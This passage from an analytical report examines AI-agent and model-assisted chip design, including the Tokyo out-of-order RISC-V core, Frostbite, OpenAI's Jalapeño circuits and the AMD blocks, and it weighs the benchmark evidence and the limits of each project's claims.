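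The encryption core is an even clearer case because it uses the same ASAP7 kit as VerCore. It runs AES, a standard encryption method, in ten rounds, each replacing 16 bytes by looking them up in a table. The agent built a separate circuit for every lookup, and the 160 copies are visible in the layout. The core has about 40 times VerCore's area but took only four times the tokens, even though the agent also designed a different version for an FPGA.

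Making a CPU core wider is much harder. A core that starts n instructions at once, each with two inputs, has to compare both inputs of every instruction with the results of all the earlier ones in the group. This takes n(n − 1) comparisons, so going from two instructions to eight raises the number from 2 to 56. Each extra instruction can also interact in new ways with wrong branch guesses, missing data and errors. Designers can copy a finished core, as AMD does in Venice, but they still have to design the original and keep the copies' caches coherent.

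Accelerators avoid many of these problems because the order of the work is known in advance. A matrix multiplication performs the same steps whatever the numbers are. VerTQ can use a 240-cycle pipeline because it doesn't have to predict what comes next, whereas a CPU with a pipeline that long would lose hundreds of cycles on every mispredicted branch. Redwood's tiles have their own memories and exchange explicit messages. According to the translated paper in 华尔街见闻, this reduces the need for complex arbitration and moves scheduling into software. Programmers then have to get the schedule right, but they can correct it after the chip is made.

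The control cores in Redwood's tiles implement a minimal version of RISC-V, so the part of Redwood that most resembles a CPU may be no more complex than VerCore. A large accelerator is good evidence that an agent can manage a big project and design efficient arithmetic, but weak evidence that the agent could build a large CPU core.

Copying also has limits, and memory bandwidth is usually the first. If each VerTQ decoder read one compressed key and value per cycle, 32 decoders at 125 MHz would need about 470 GB/s. In Qwen3-4B, four queries share each key-value pair, which could reduce this to about 120 GB/s, still more than the Jetson's memory provides. Commercial accelerators devote whole dies and thousands of connections to memory bandwidth. Verkor simulated the memory, and Redwood reaches its external memory through a standard bus, so a memory controller is still needed.

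## An out-of-order core from Tokyo, and Frostbite

VerCore and Hsu's similar core both start one instruction per clock cycle and execute instructions in program order. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes an agent-designed core from the University of Tokyo that starts up to three instructions per cycle and executes them out of order. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), which followed in November, describes a CPU meant to avoid most of the hardware that out-of-order execution requires. The Tokyo core runs on an FPGA, while Frostbite exists only as a layout and in simulation.

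### From one instruction at a time to three

The Tokyo agents started with a single-cycle core and rebuilt it in stages. Itoh and Kadomoto ran CoreMark on an FPGA board at each stage listed below. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Stage | CoreMark/MHz | Clock (MHz) | Rounds per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cycle core | 1.36 | 25 | 34 |
| Five-stage pipeline | 2.87 | 100 | 287 |
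| Two instructions per cycle, in order | 3.32 | 100 | 332 |
| Three instructions per cycle, out of order | 5.44 | 100 | 544 |
| Final version | 5.61 | 130 | 730 |

The pipeline allowed a clock four times as fast because each stage does only part of the work on an instruction. But it doesn't explain why the score per megahertz doubled. A pipeline normally lowers that score slightly, because cycles are wasted on wrong branch guesses and on waiting for late results.

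The likely explanation is that the first core used RV32I and had to multiply in software, while the later ones used RV32IM, which adds multiplication and division instructions. The difference matters for CoreMark's matrix arithmetic. If the single-cycle core finished one instruction per cycle, it needed about 735,000 instructions for each round of CoreMark. The final core needed about 285,000.

Starting two instructions per cycle added only 16%. An in-order core can fill its second slot only if the next instruction in the program is ready, and that instruction often depends on the result of the one before it.

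The next step added a third instruction per cycle and out-of-order execution. Together, these changes increased work per cycle by 64%, the largest gain after the multiplier. Like Zen 5, the new core renames registers and lets ready instructions run before earlier ones that are still waiting. On CoreMark, the final version averages 1.6 instructions per cycle, just over half its maximum.

The agents then rearranged the pipeline for a faster clock and made two smaller improvements. One was a two-way branch target buffer, a table of earlier jump destinations. It can hold both of two jumps that would share an entry in a simpler table and keep overwriting each other. The other was register-move aliasing, which lets instructions that follow a register-to-register copy use the original register instead of waiting for the copy.

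The signals for register-move aliasing at first arrived 0.29 nanoseconds too late for the 7.7-nanosecond clock cycle. The agents moved the extra data out of the instruction queue into a separate small memory, and the finished core met its clock period with 0.003 nanoseconds to spare.

Itoh and Kadomoto also ran 18 of the 19 programs in Embench-IoT, another set of benchmarks for embedded processors; the other program didn't fit in the core's memory. On average, the core did 1.76 times as much work per megahertz as Arm's Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller core. Its lead on CoreMark is similar, since Arm lists the Cortex-M4 at about 3.4 CoreMark/MHz, so the agents don't seem to have tuned the core to CoreMark alone.

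### What the human did

A person set the goal for each stage, suggested directions such as multiple issue and out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design, wrote the RTL, tested it and analysed the results. During part of the project, OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did the implementation.

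The tests compared the core with a Python model of the instruction set after every completed instruction. Before accepting the final version, the team also required a full simulation and two separate runs on the board to produce the same output.

Itoh and Kadomoto give partial records for three late changes: the two improvements above and the repair of a faulty predictor. The human sent 11 messages in all. The coordinating agent issued 18 tasks and 24 reviews, and the agents under it produced 29 versions of the design. They simulated 27 of these, laid out six for the FPGA and ran two on the board. These counts don't cover the earlier stages, including the move to out-of-order execution, which may well have needed more guidance.

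The Tokyo team could look at each core before suggesting the next step, whereas Verkor put its main decisions into one request. The Tokyo project is therefore good evidence that agents can build an out-of-order core, but weaker evidence that they can plan one.

### Comparison with NaxRiscv

Itoh and Kadomoto write that their core has a higher CoreMark/MHz score than published open-source 32-bit soft cores, which are processors intended for FPGAs. The closest in their comparison is NaxRiscv, a human-designed out-of-order RISC-V core that scores 5.02. The Tokyo core scores 5.61, which is 12% higher. SonicBOOM scored 6.2 in 2020, but it is a 64-bit design.

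The agents' core uses far more logic for this, 30,344 LUTs compared with about 13,300 for NaxRiscv. NaxRiscv also has a faster clock, 155 MHz, so it should complete about 778 rounds per second, some 6% more than the Tokyo core. But the NaxRiscv figures come from a faster speed grade of FPGA than the one on the Tokyo team's board. On equal hardware, the Tokyo core would probably be faster.

A 12% lead per megahertz is also small for CoreMark, and differences in the two cores' compiler settings and memories could account for all of it. It is safer to treat the cores as roughly equal in performance per clock cycle, though the agents' version is more than twice as large.

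NaxRiscv also supports caches and virtual memory and can run Linux. The Tokyo core has no caches or virtual memory. It runs a single program without an operating system, using 32 KB of instruction memory and 64 KB of data memory inside the FPGA.

The missing caches matter particularly for an out-of-order core. In a commercial processor, much of the benefit of out-of-order execution comes from running later instructions while earlier ones wait for data missing from the cache. The Tokyo core keeps all its data in fast memory on the same chip, so it never faces a long wait of this kind, and the agents didn't have to design the logic that handles it. No one has fabricated the core.

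NaxRiscv's code is public, so the objection about training data applies here as it does to VerCore. Again, the agents' mistakes suggest that they didn't simply copy the code, and one mistake took a lot of work to track down.

### The load-predictor fault

In an out-of-order core, a load, which reads from memory, may be ready to run while an earlier store, which writes to memory, is still waiting for its address. If the load goes ahead and the store turns out to write to the same place, the load has fetched an old value and the core has to run it again. This is called a replay. To avoid repeated replays, the Tokyo core has a load-wait predictor, which records which loads should wait for earlier stores.

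The fault appeared after the agents had added a better branch predictor (a small version of TAGE) and a stack for subroutine return addresses. The changed core needed fewer cycles than the old one in a test of 10 CoreMark rounds, but 9.98% more over 8,000 rounds on the FPGA. The implementation agent repeated the board run and rejected the change. A full simulation confirmed the board's cycle count but took over three hours longer.

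The coordinating agent then had another agent measure each round separately. From round 2 to round 237, the changed core used 2.62% fewer cycles than the old one. It suddenly slowed down at round 238, and from round 239 to round 2,000 it used 10.29% more cycles. The old core ran the same version of the test program at a steady speed for 300 rounds, so the program didn't cause the slowdown.

Next, the agents traced the core's internal state and disabled parts of the core to see which mattered. They found the cause in the load-wait predictor. After a replay, the core stored the value 7 for that load, which made the load wait until older stores had finished. A load that always waits cannot read an old value, so it caused no more replays. But only another replay could update the predictor's entry, so the load waited every time from then on. While it waited, it occupied a place that another memory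 operation could have used.

The coordinating agent asked for a repair that would not leave a load stuck this way. It compared the options and chose one that needed no extra storage. With this repair, the core clears the predictor's entry instead of storing a 7. The sudden slowdown disappeared in a simulation of 400 rounds, and the repair went into the final core.

The changed core produced correct results throughout, so a test that checked only its answers would have missed the fault. A score calculated from a few simulated rounds, as VerCore's presumably was, would have made the change look like an improvement. VerCore has no predictor that could get stuck like this, but a commercial core has several, and their contents can take a long time to settle.

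### HWE Bench

The developer of openTPU has tried a similar task without a human choosing the direction, in a project called auto-arch-tournament, or HWE Bench. The project is unrelated to *HWE-Bench* (2026), a collection of 417 real hardware bugs for agents to repair.

AI Beat (2026) describes the method, which comes from autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 to improve the training of neural networks. In each round, one agent writes three competing proposals for a faster RISC-V core, such as a new kind of branch prediction, and another edits a separate copy of the RTL for each. The system keeps a change only if it passes formal verification and a comparison with a reference model, fits on an FPGA, and makes CoreMark run faster.

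The agents started with a five-stage core that had multiplication and division but no caches or branch prediction. In an April 2026 run, they tried 73 ideas in just under 10 hours and kept 10. The core went from 301 to 577 CoreMark rounds per second and used 40% fewer LUTs. Its clock rose from 135 to 199 MHz and its score from 2.2 to 2.9 CoreMark/MHz, so the faster clock contributed more than the extra work per cycle.

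One successful change made the core assume that backward branches will be taken, which is usually right because a loop jumps back to its start. Another moved division, which had been slowing down the main arithmetic unit, into a separate unit that takes several cycles. AI Beat reports that this also halved the LUT count. A third reorganised a performance counter that apparently belonged to the core's verification interface. A commercial core could leave out such a counter.

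AI Beat puts the winning core 13% ahead of VexRiscv, a well-known open in-order core, per megahertz and 56% ahead in total speed. The 56% figure is an estimate because, as Itoh and Kadomoto point out, the standard test multiplies a simulated score by the clock speed from the layout software and never runs the core on a physical board. CoreMark is also the only performance measure, so the system would accept a change that improved the CoreMark score even if it slowed other programs.

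The winner scores 2.9 CoreMark/MHz, almost exactly what the Tokyo core scored when it also had a five-stage pipeline. The Tokyo agents beat that score by rebuilding the core for multiple issue and out-of-order execution, at a human's suggestion. A system that keeps only immediate improvements would probably struggle to do this, because a half-finished out-of-order core may well be slower than a good in-order one. AI Beat considers it an open question whether the method would work for out-of-order cores, memory hierarchies or cache coherence. A longer run or a newer model might get further, especially if the agents could propose larger changes.

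### Interaction nets

Out-of-order cores need so much bookkeeping partly because, in most languages, one part of a program can change a variable that another part uses. The hardware therefore has to work out which instructions depend on each other while the program is running. Architect Labs wanted Frostbite to avoid this work by using interaction nets, a model of computation from 1990 that makes the dependencies explicit.

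An interaction net is a set of nodes connected by wires. Each node has one main connection, called its principal port, and may have others. When a wire joins the principal ports of two nodes, they form an active pair, and a fixed rule replaces them with new nodes or wires. The program runs by repeating these replacements until no active pairs remain.

Addition is a simple example. Suppose a chain of S nodes, one for each unit, represents a number and ends in a zero node. An addition node faces the first number. When it meets an S, the rule moves that S to the output and connects the addition node to the rest of the chain. When it meets the zero, both nodes disappear and the second number joins the output. Calculating 2 + 3 takes three replacements, two for the S nodes and one for the zero. Practical systems can store ordinary binary numbers in their nodes, so they don't have to count this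 way.

A node has only one principal port, so it cannot belong to two active pairs at once. The hardware can therefore process the pairs in any order, or all together, and get the same result. Each value also has exactly one user, so a program has to copy a value to use it twice. Two parts of a program cannot change the same data, which removes much of the need for cache coherence.

Architect Labs illustrates the parallelism with the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none can attack another. Solving it takes 3,183 replacements in the net, but the longest sequence in which each replacement depends on the one before is 262 steps, so on average about 12 replacements could happen at once.

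Frostbite wouldn't necessarily solve the puzzle 12 times as fast as an ordinary processor, because a replacement is a different unit of work from a conventional instruction, and the C++ version of the program may need fewer steps. Some calculations also have little parallelism in any form. Most steps in SHA-256, a standard checksum algorithm and one of Frostbite's test programs, need the previous step's result.

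### How the agents designed Frostbite

According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), humans chose what the chip should be good at by selecting 25 test programs. The agents then read research papers, built simple Python models of possible designs and settled on interaction nets. They described their plan in a 141-page document. The team deleted it after the first version of the RTL because many of the plan's figures turned out to be physically impossible.

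*AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team also created a specification language, because the agents tended to drift when they worked from ordinary English descriptions. The team used the language to write a software model of the whole chip. Groups of agents proposed changes in parallel and tested them on a fast model of this kind. They considered 58 ideas and kept 37.

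Frostbite consists of small processing tiles. Although nobody had requested this feature, an idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour, or powers down if there is none to take. Software for multicore computers has long shared out work in a similar way, but TechSpot presents the feature as unexpected in Frostbite.

Architect Labs exaggerates when it says that its AI systems "discovered" the architecture and started with "zero architectural priors". The agents had no processor to copy, but interaction nets were already decades old, and the company itself recommends an article by the start-up Tendrils on why interaction nets suit hardware. Tendrils also created Vine, the language used to program Frostbite. The agents seem to have chosen an unusual existing idea and worked out how to build it. That is still a much larger share of the design than Verkor's agent had in VerCore.

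### Size and clock speed

Architect Labs tested a group of four Frostbite tiles with four nodes of third-level cache. Faisal gives its area as 0.792 mm² in a 7 nm process, which is about 280 times the area of VerCore's ASAP7 layout. At the densities of AMD's 7 nm core and cache dies, the group would have roughly 40 to 90 million transistors. Venice has between 2,000 and 5,000 times as many.

Like Redwood, Frostbite consists of repeated tiles, so its area may overstate how much distinct circuitry the agents had to design. But its control logic is probably harder to design than an accelerator's, because the tiles must handle branches, recursion and work that arises while the program runs.

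The clock speed was 800 MHz after synthesis but 500 MHz in the finished layout. Synthesis software has to estimate wire lengths, and the real wires may be longer. VerCore's layout reached 1.48 GHz, though a slow clock is less of a drawback for a chip that does many things at once.

### The 4.59-fold gain

Architect Labs reports that Frostbite achieves 4.59 times the performance per watt of "a modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU". "Superscalar" means only that a CPU can start more than one instruction per cycle. According to Faisal, the reference core can start two and keeps them in program order. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) also identifies it as an in-order core. Architect Labs won't name the CPU, citing legal reasons.

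TechSpot calls the reference core modest and compares it to the small cores that handle background tasks in phones. It is slow compared with Zen 5, but phone makers use such cores because they need little energy, and a large out-of-order core usually does less work per watt. An in-order core is therefore a reasonable choice for an efficiency test, though the result doesn't show how Frostbite's speed would compare with that of a server core.

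The agents could tune the design on 10 of the 25 programs. Frostbite's advantage was 6.02-fold on those and 3.83-fold on the other 15. The headline figure is the geometric mean over all 25, so 3.83 is a better guide to programs the agents hadn't seen.

Even 3.83 may be a little high, because some of the 15 test programs closely resemble the ones used for tuning. For example, the agents tuned Frostbite on merge sort, and the final test included quicksort, another sorting method that splits a list into parts. Architect Labs also didn't fix the whole set in advance. It added five of the programs later, though these make the test more realistic because they are more practical, such as a decompressor and a filter for noisy measurements.

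Several programs were also very small, a weakness they share with CoreMark. Architect Labs took three of them from an established set of parallel benchmarks and shrank them by a factor of 64, because the normal versions were unsuitable for exploratory work. Much of their data may therefore fit in the memories beside the tiles, whereas a larger program would have to fetch more from outside the chip, which takes more time and energy.

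The company claims an even larger gain, 8.77-fold, in performance per unit of area. The reference core measures 0.895 mm², slightly more than Frostbite's four tiles together. If the two ratios come from the same tests, Frostbite was nearly 8 times as fast as the reference core and used about 1.7 times as much power. Some of that speed advantage presumably comes from running four tiles against a single core. The result also depends on how well the test programs used the reference core's hardware. Matrix multiplication, for instance, runs much faster on many conventional cores if the program uses their vector instructions, which process several numbers at once.

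All these results predate fabrication. TechSpot notes that the power figures come from models, and *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* (Dosi, 2026) also describes the gain as simulated. According to Faisal, Architect Labs expects that checking its estimates against real silicon would take several tape-outs. A power model could easily be wrong by tens of per cent, but it would have to be wrong almost fourfold to erase the whole advantage on the 15 programs.

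Architect Labs plans to put Frostbite on an FPGA and let anyone run programs on it. Outsiders could then test larger programs and look for errors, although an FPGA wouldn't confirm the power figures. Users would have to write the programs in Vine, because Frostbite cannot run existing x86 or Arm software. The new instruction set also made testing harder for Architect Labs, which had no equivalent of Spike to compare Frostbite with.

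## Jalapeño and AMD's processors: AI-designed circuits inside production chips

VerTQ, Redwood, the Tokyo core and Frostbite are all much smaller than commercial flagships, and nobody has manufactured any of them. But Jalapeño, OpenAI's first AI accelerator, is a working chip of flagship size that contains AI-written circuits. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced it in June 2026. A human team designed it and used language models to improve some of its circuits, so it is AI-assisted rather than agent-designed. In November, OpenAI reported similar work on AMD's processors.

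### The chip

Jalapeño is designed to run trained language models (inference), not to train them. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor* describes the die as reticle-sized, meaning its area is close to the reticle limit of 858 mm². OpenAI's announcements give neither a process node nor a transistor count. Dies of this size in NVIDIA's last three generations have roughly 80 to 170 billion transistors. If Jalapeño is similar, it has very roughly a million times as many transistors as VerCore.

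Jalapeño has 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A core can read its own memory slice quickly and with a predictable delay. Like the tiles in Redwood, the cores exchange data explicitly, so software has to plan where all the data goes. The chip has 216 GB of HBM4 memory with a bandwidth of 15.4 TB/s, about two thirds of the bandwidth of AMD's MI455X.

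The first chips run at 1.7 GHz, and OpenAI plans to raise this to 1.8 GHz. Their peak speed is 13.4 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. A multiplication and its accompanying addition usually count as two operations, so this is about four million multiplications per clock cycle. Up to 128 chips can work together as a local group, and up to 2,048 as a larger system.

### Measured speed and efficiency

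In August, OpenAI published results from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares Jalapeño with two versions of NVIDIA's Blackwell, the GB200 and the GB300. OpenAI divided each chip's speed by its rated power, which is 700 W for Jalapeño, 1,200 W for the GB200 and 1,400 W for the GB300. Multiplying these results by the same ratings gives the speed per chip in the last column.

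| Language model | NVIDIA chip | Tokens per second per kW, Jalapeño and NVIDIA | Tokens per second per chip, Jalapeño and NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 59,800 and 54,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 13,700 and 16,500 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 12,700 and 16,600 |

At peak throughput, Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt, but it has lower throughput per chip than the GB300 on the two larger models. It finishes a request 1.7 to 3.6 times sooner. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 W for long in these tests, so it is more efficient than its power rating implies, though the NVIDIA chips may also have stayed below their ratings.

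In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) confirm that SemiAnalysis checked the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory. They also found that models did as well on a set of school mathematics problems on Jalapeño as on NVIDIA chips, which suggests that the chip's arithmetic is accurate enough. But OpenAI supplied all the figures, and SemiAnalysis has not seen Jalapeño results from its own newer benchmark, whose long conversations are closer to real use.

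Shan and colleagues also think Jalapeño should be compared with Rubin rather than Blackwell. Jalapeño and Rubin both use the newer HBM4 memory, and Rubin systems were starting to reach customers while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. They put Rubin's performance per megawatt at 5.4 times that of the GB200. That figure comes from NVIDIA's claims and a different test, so it cannot be compared directly with Jalapeño's 1.9, but Jalapeño may well be behind Rubin.

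Jalapeño had been fabricated, a stage no agent-designed chip of 2026 had reached. In August, OpenAI was still qualifying it for production and planned to start using it in data centres by the end of the year.

### What OpenAI, Broadcom and the models did

Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design, with some help from Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) credits Broadcom with the networking and the "silicon implementation", which normally means turning RTL into a layout that a factory can make. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributed the circuit boards and racks.

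OpenAI's models had a narrower role. They explored alternative versions of circuits, helped shorten the cycle of changing, measuring and verifying the design, and optimised the arithmetic. After the chip came back from the factory, newer models wrote programs for it. Some of these programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by human experts, but this was an improvement in software, not in the chip's design.

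The circuit work began in early 2025, when models were much weaker than those of late 2026. 郑 (2026), in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, says that OpenAI used o3-mini, a small reasoning model, while 凤凰网 says it used GPT-4o. The models worked on parts of two units that every core contains. In the vector unit, which processes lists of numbers, they changed floating-point adders and multipliers, conversions between number formats, and the circuits that sum a list. In the matrix unit, they changed the circuits for low-precision dot products, the sums of products from which matrix multiplication is built.

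At the Hot Chips conference in August, OpenAI's engineers said they had combined an internal model with XLS, an open-source hardware language that began at Google. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the team made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. XLS probably made these late changes easier, because an engineer or a model can describe a calculation without fixing its pipeline stages, and the compiler decides where to put the registers.

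### How a model rewrites an arithmetic circuit

Synthesis software already simplifies logic, but it usually has to keep the register positions and arithmetic units specified in the RTL. A model that edits the RTL can change both. 郑 illustrates this with a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit integers and adds the products.

Each product has 16 bits, and adding the 16 products takes 15 additions. If the circuit adds them one after another, the last addition has to wait for the other 14. A tree also uses 15 additions, but it is faster because it adds the products in pairs, then keeps adding the resulting sums in pairs until one sum remains after four layers.

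The next decision is where to put a pipeline register, which stores the intermediate results at the end of a clock cycle. The sums get one bit longer with each layer, but there are half as many of them:

| Position of the register | Numbers to store | Bits to store |
|---|---|---|
| After the multiplications | 16 of 16 bits | 256 |
| After the first layer | 8 of 17 bits | 136 |
| After the second layer | 4 of 18 bits | 72 |
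| After the third layer | 2 of 19 bits | 38 |

Moving the register from the first position to the third saves 184 flip-flops, or around 1,000 gate equivalents. But the first clock cycle then has to fit two layers of additions as well as the multiplications, and if these take too long, the clock must slow down. The best position depends on how fast the clock and the adders are, so it helps to try many versions, which models can do with little effort.

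Another option is to share hardware. If a core never uses two adders at the same time, one adder could replace both. The circuit then needs multiplexers to choose between the two sets of inputs, and one set may have to travel further across the chip. The shared version has fewer gates, but it may be slower, or even larger once the layout software has added the wiring and signal boosters.

Floating-point numbers leave less freedom because the circuit rounds after each operation. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. If the circuit adds the two 1s first, the answer is 258. A model that rearranges additions to save area can therefore change the results. It also has to preserve the rules for infinities and invalid numbers, unless the designers decide the chip doesn't need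 them, as Verkor did for VerTQ.

### Checking the new circuit against the old one

If the registers stay in place, software can compare the old and new logic between them one piece at a time, looking for any input that makes their outputs differ. For a small circuit, the engineers could even test every possible input. A multiplier for two 16-bit numbers has 2^32 of them, about 4.3 billion.

If the model has moved a register, the two circuits no longer store the same values, and the comparison has to cover many clock cycles. This is called sequential equivalence checking. Suppose the old circuit's registers hold s and the new circuit's hold t. The software needs a relation R(s, t), which defines when two states correspond, and has to prove two things:

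1. R holds when both circuits have just been reset.
2. If R holds and both circuits receive the same permitted input, they give the same output, and R holds again in the next cycle.

The outputs therefore agree for every permitted sequence of inputs, however long. In the dot-product example, the old register might store eight sums and the new one four. R would then be the condition that each number in the new register equals the sum of two numbers in the old one.

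A change in timing makes the check harder. The models shortened one of Jalapeño's multipliers from two clock cycles to one, so its results arrive a cycle earlier. The check has to compare each result with the one the old circuit produces a cycle later, and the circuits that collect the results may also need changes.

Pauses are a common source of errors. A multiplier has to hold its result when the receiving circuit isn't ready. A two-stage pipeline can have two results in progress and a one-stage pipeline only one, so the shorter version must stop accepting new numbers sooner or it will overwrite an answer. A test that never pauses the receiver would not find this fault. The equivalence check would find it if the check finishes, but on a circuit with many possible states the software may run out of time before proving whether the two versions match.

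OpenAI says its models used chip-design software from Synopsys in the AMD project to check that each edit preserved a block's behaviour. 郑 points out that OpenAI has not disclosed which equivalence checks it ran or how many versions the models tried.

The existing circuit is a great advantage in this kind of work because it defines the correct output for every input, including cases nobody thought to write down. Verkor's agent also had a reference model for VerCore, called Spike, but Spike defines only what each instruction should do, and the agent compared VerCore with Spike only on the programs it ran.

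### Area savings in Jalapeño

OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. The multiplier that went from two cycles to one also shrank by about 15%, as did an adder that still takes two cycles.

At Hot Chips, OpenAI reported a 56% improvement in PPA for a BF16 multiplier over a human baseline. This may be the same multiplier, since halving the time and reducing the area by 15% lowers their product by 57.5%, close to the reported 56%.

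凤凰网 reports that tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. Those tests can show that the new circuits work at the intended speed, but the savings figures must come mainly from synthesis results, because they are measured in standard cells and there is no sign that anyone manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits for comparison.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "massive area reductions" on a company podcast, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. That is an exaggeration for the chip as a whole, because caches, memory interfaces and network links take up much of an accelerator, and the models' reported savings don't apply to them. If the logic of the vector and matrix units fills a third of the die, which is only a guess, the changes saved about 4% of the total area.

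A 4% saving is still useful on a die that cannot get any bigger. With matrix units 10% smaller, the team could fit 11% more of them into the same space, and OpenAI says it used the savings to add computing power. Each copy of the improved circuit on the chip also brings the same saving.

### Nine months or 16

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and believes this is the fastest development of any high-performance chip of its kind. OpenAI also writes that the chip went "from design to production in nine months", but tape-out comes before production, and the chip was still at the sample stage the following August.

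Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024, to tape-out. The nine-month figure starts later, at the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's account of the conference talk, which dates the architecture concept to late 2024 and the tape-out to late 2025. The team therefore spent about seven months on hiring and architecture before it began writing RTL.

The longer count, 16 months, is probably the better one to compare with other projects. Verkor estimates that a new leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months. Nine months would be half the lower limit, which fits Roach's claim in *‘This is how AI should be used’* (2026) that OpenAI halved typical development times. Sixteen months is only 11% below the lower limit, though less than half the upper one, and is still very fast for a team's first chip.

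OpenAI gives three reasons for the speed: close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and the use of models for "parts of the design and optimization process". It doesn't say how much each contributed, and there is no similar project without AI to compare with. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also mention a large budget, pragmatic decisions and an exceptionally good team.

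AI probably accounted for only a modest share of the time saved. Brockman says the models found optimisations that would have taken human designers weeks. Those weeks would add up if there were many such circuits, but engineers can work on several at once, and a team short of time could have kept the larger versions. The team also froze the RTL in 2025, before the strongest chip-design agents existed. Broadcom, by contrast, had years of experience with large accelerators and could presumably supply tested memory and networking circuits that a new team would need a long time to develop.

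The models may have helped more by making late changes safer. A team that can rewrite and recheck a circuit in a day can keep adjusting the design for longer before it has to freeze the RTL, so the benefit would be a better chip as much as an earlier one. The evidence for better circuits is stronger than the evidence for a shorter schedule, because OpenAI could measure each circuit before and after the change.

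### AMD's GPU and CPU blocks

Jalapeño was a new design, so its first circuits may have left plenty of room for improvement. AMD's GPUs are a harder test because engineers have refined them over many generations. OpenAI describes applying the same approach to AMD's hardware in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on 18 November 2026.

The models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, including circuits for calculation, control and data movement. The best result was a 14% improvement in PPA. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and others in the design files for later versions. AMD also confirmed gains of less than 10% in important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

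The 14% is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not said how it combined power, performance and area. If it multiplied them, the figure could come from a 5% improvement in each (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86) or from a 14% cut in area with no change in power or speed. The difference matters to AMD, which might need lower power in one block and a faster clock in another.

The 14% figure is the highest gain among selected blocks, although the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, suggests that it applies to the whole GPU. If a block takes up 2% of the die, making it 14% smaller reduces the die by less than 0.3%.

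OpenAI says the two companies made about a year's progress in less than five months. Ferreira qualifies the claim with "allegedly", which is fair because the comparison depends on an estimate of how fast AMD's engineers would have improved the same blocks. The estimate also covers only refining existing blocks, which is one part of a chip project.

AMD's decision to use some of the changes is better evidence than any of the percentages. A faulty block could make an expensive set of masks useless, so AMD presumably put the changes through its normal verification. But there are no measurements from silicon yet, and the gains could shrink in the finished chip. A faster multiplier, for example, doesn't raise the clock speed if the rounding circuit after it is now the slowest part.

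### OpenAI's tests on small RISC-V cores

OpenAI also tested how well its models could improve or design a complete processor core, using two open 32-bit RISC-V designs, PicoRV32 and Ibex. PicoRV32's developer prioritized small size over speed, and the core averages about four clock cycles per instruction. Ibex is a more conventional microcontroller core with a short pipeline, and its usual versions have a few tens of thousands of gate equivalents. Both are therefore roughly VerCore's size or smaller.

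In one task, the model received the existing RTL and had to increase the core's throughput. In the other, it received only a written specification and a template for the connections, and had to choose the pipeline and arithmetic units. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across five models, both tasks, both cores and several token budgets.

A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. Otherwise, its score depended on how many instructions it completed per clock cycle on programs the model had not seen, and on the clock frequency estimated by Yosys, an open-source synthesis program. Multiplying the two gives instructions per second, though the published score is normalised.

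When editing existing RTL, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and used about 112,000 tokens per run. On PicoRV32, its average was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model from the same year. All five models did better when they started from the specification, with GPT-6.2 Astra averaging just over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex.

A model given the existing RTL starts with a working core, but it has to work out how that core functions and keep all its parts consistent while changing them. A model that starts afresh can choose a familiar structure, and small RISC-V cores are common in public code. It can also do less work, as OpenAI acknowledges, by leaving out performance counters or extra instructions that the original core has. The higher scores therefore don't prove that the new cores would be better products.

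The area limit was also generous. At sixteen times the size of Ibex, it allowed several hundred thousand gate equivalents, close to the estimate for the 2015 version of BOOM without its caches. A model could use that area for out-of-order execution, or just for a larger multiplier and a longer pipeline, without losing points for size. In a commercial microcontroller, where the core has to be cheap, a small speed gain would not justify a core several times larger.

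OpenAI presents this work as a measure of end-to-end chip design, but the scoring stops at synthesis. These cores could lose speed in layout, as Frostbite did. Hsu's agent took a similar core to a checked layout, but it used far more tokens, so OpenAI's models might do considerably better with more tokens.

### Improving a block and designing a chip

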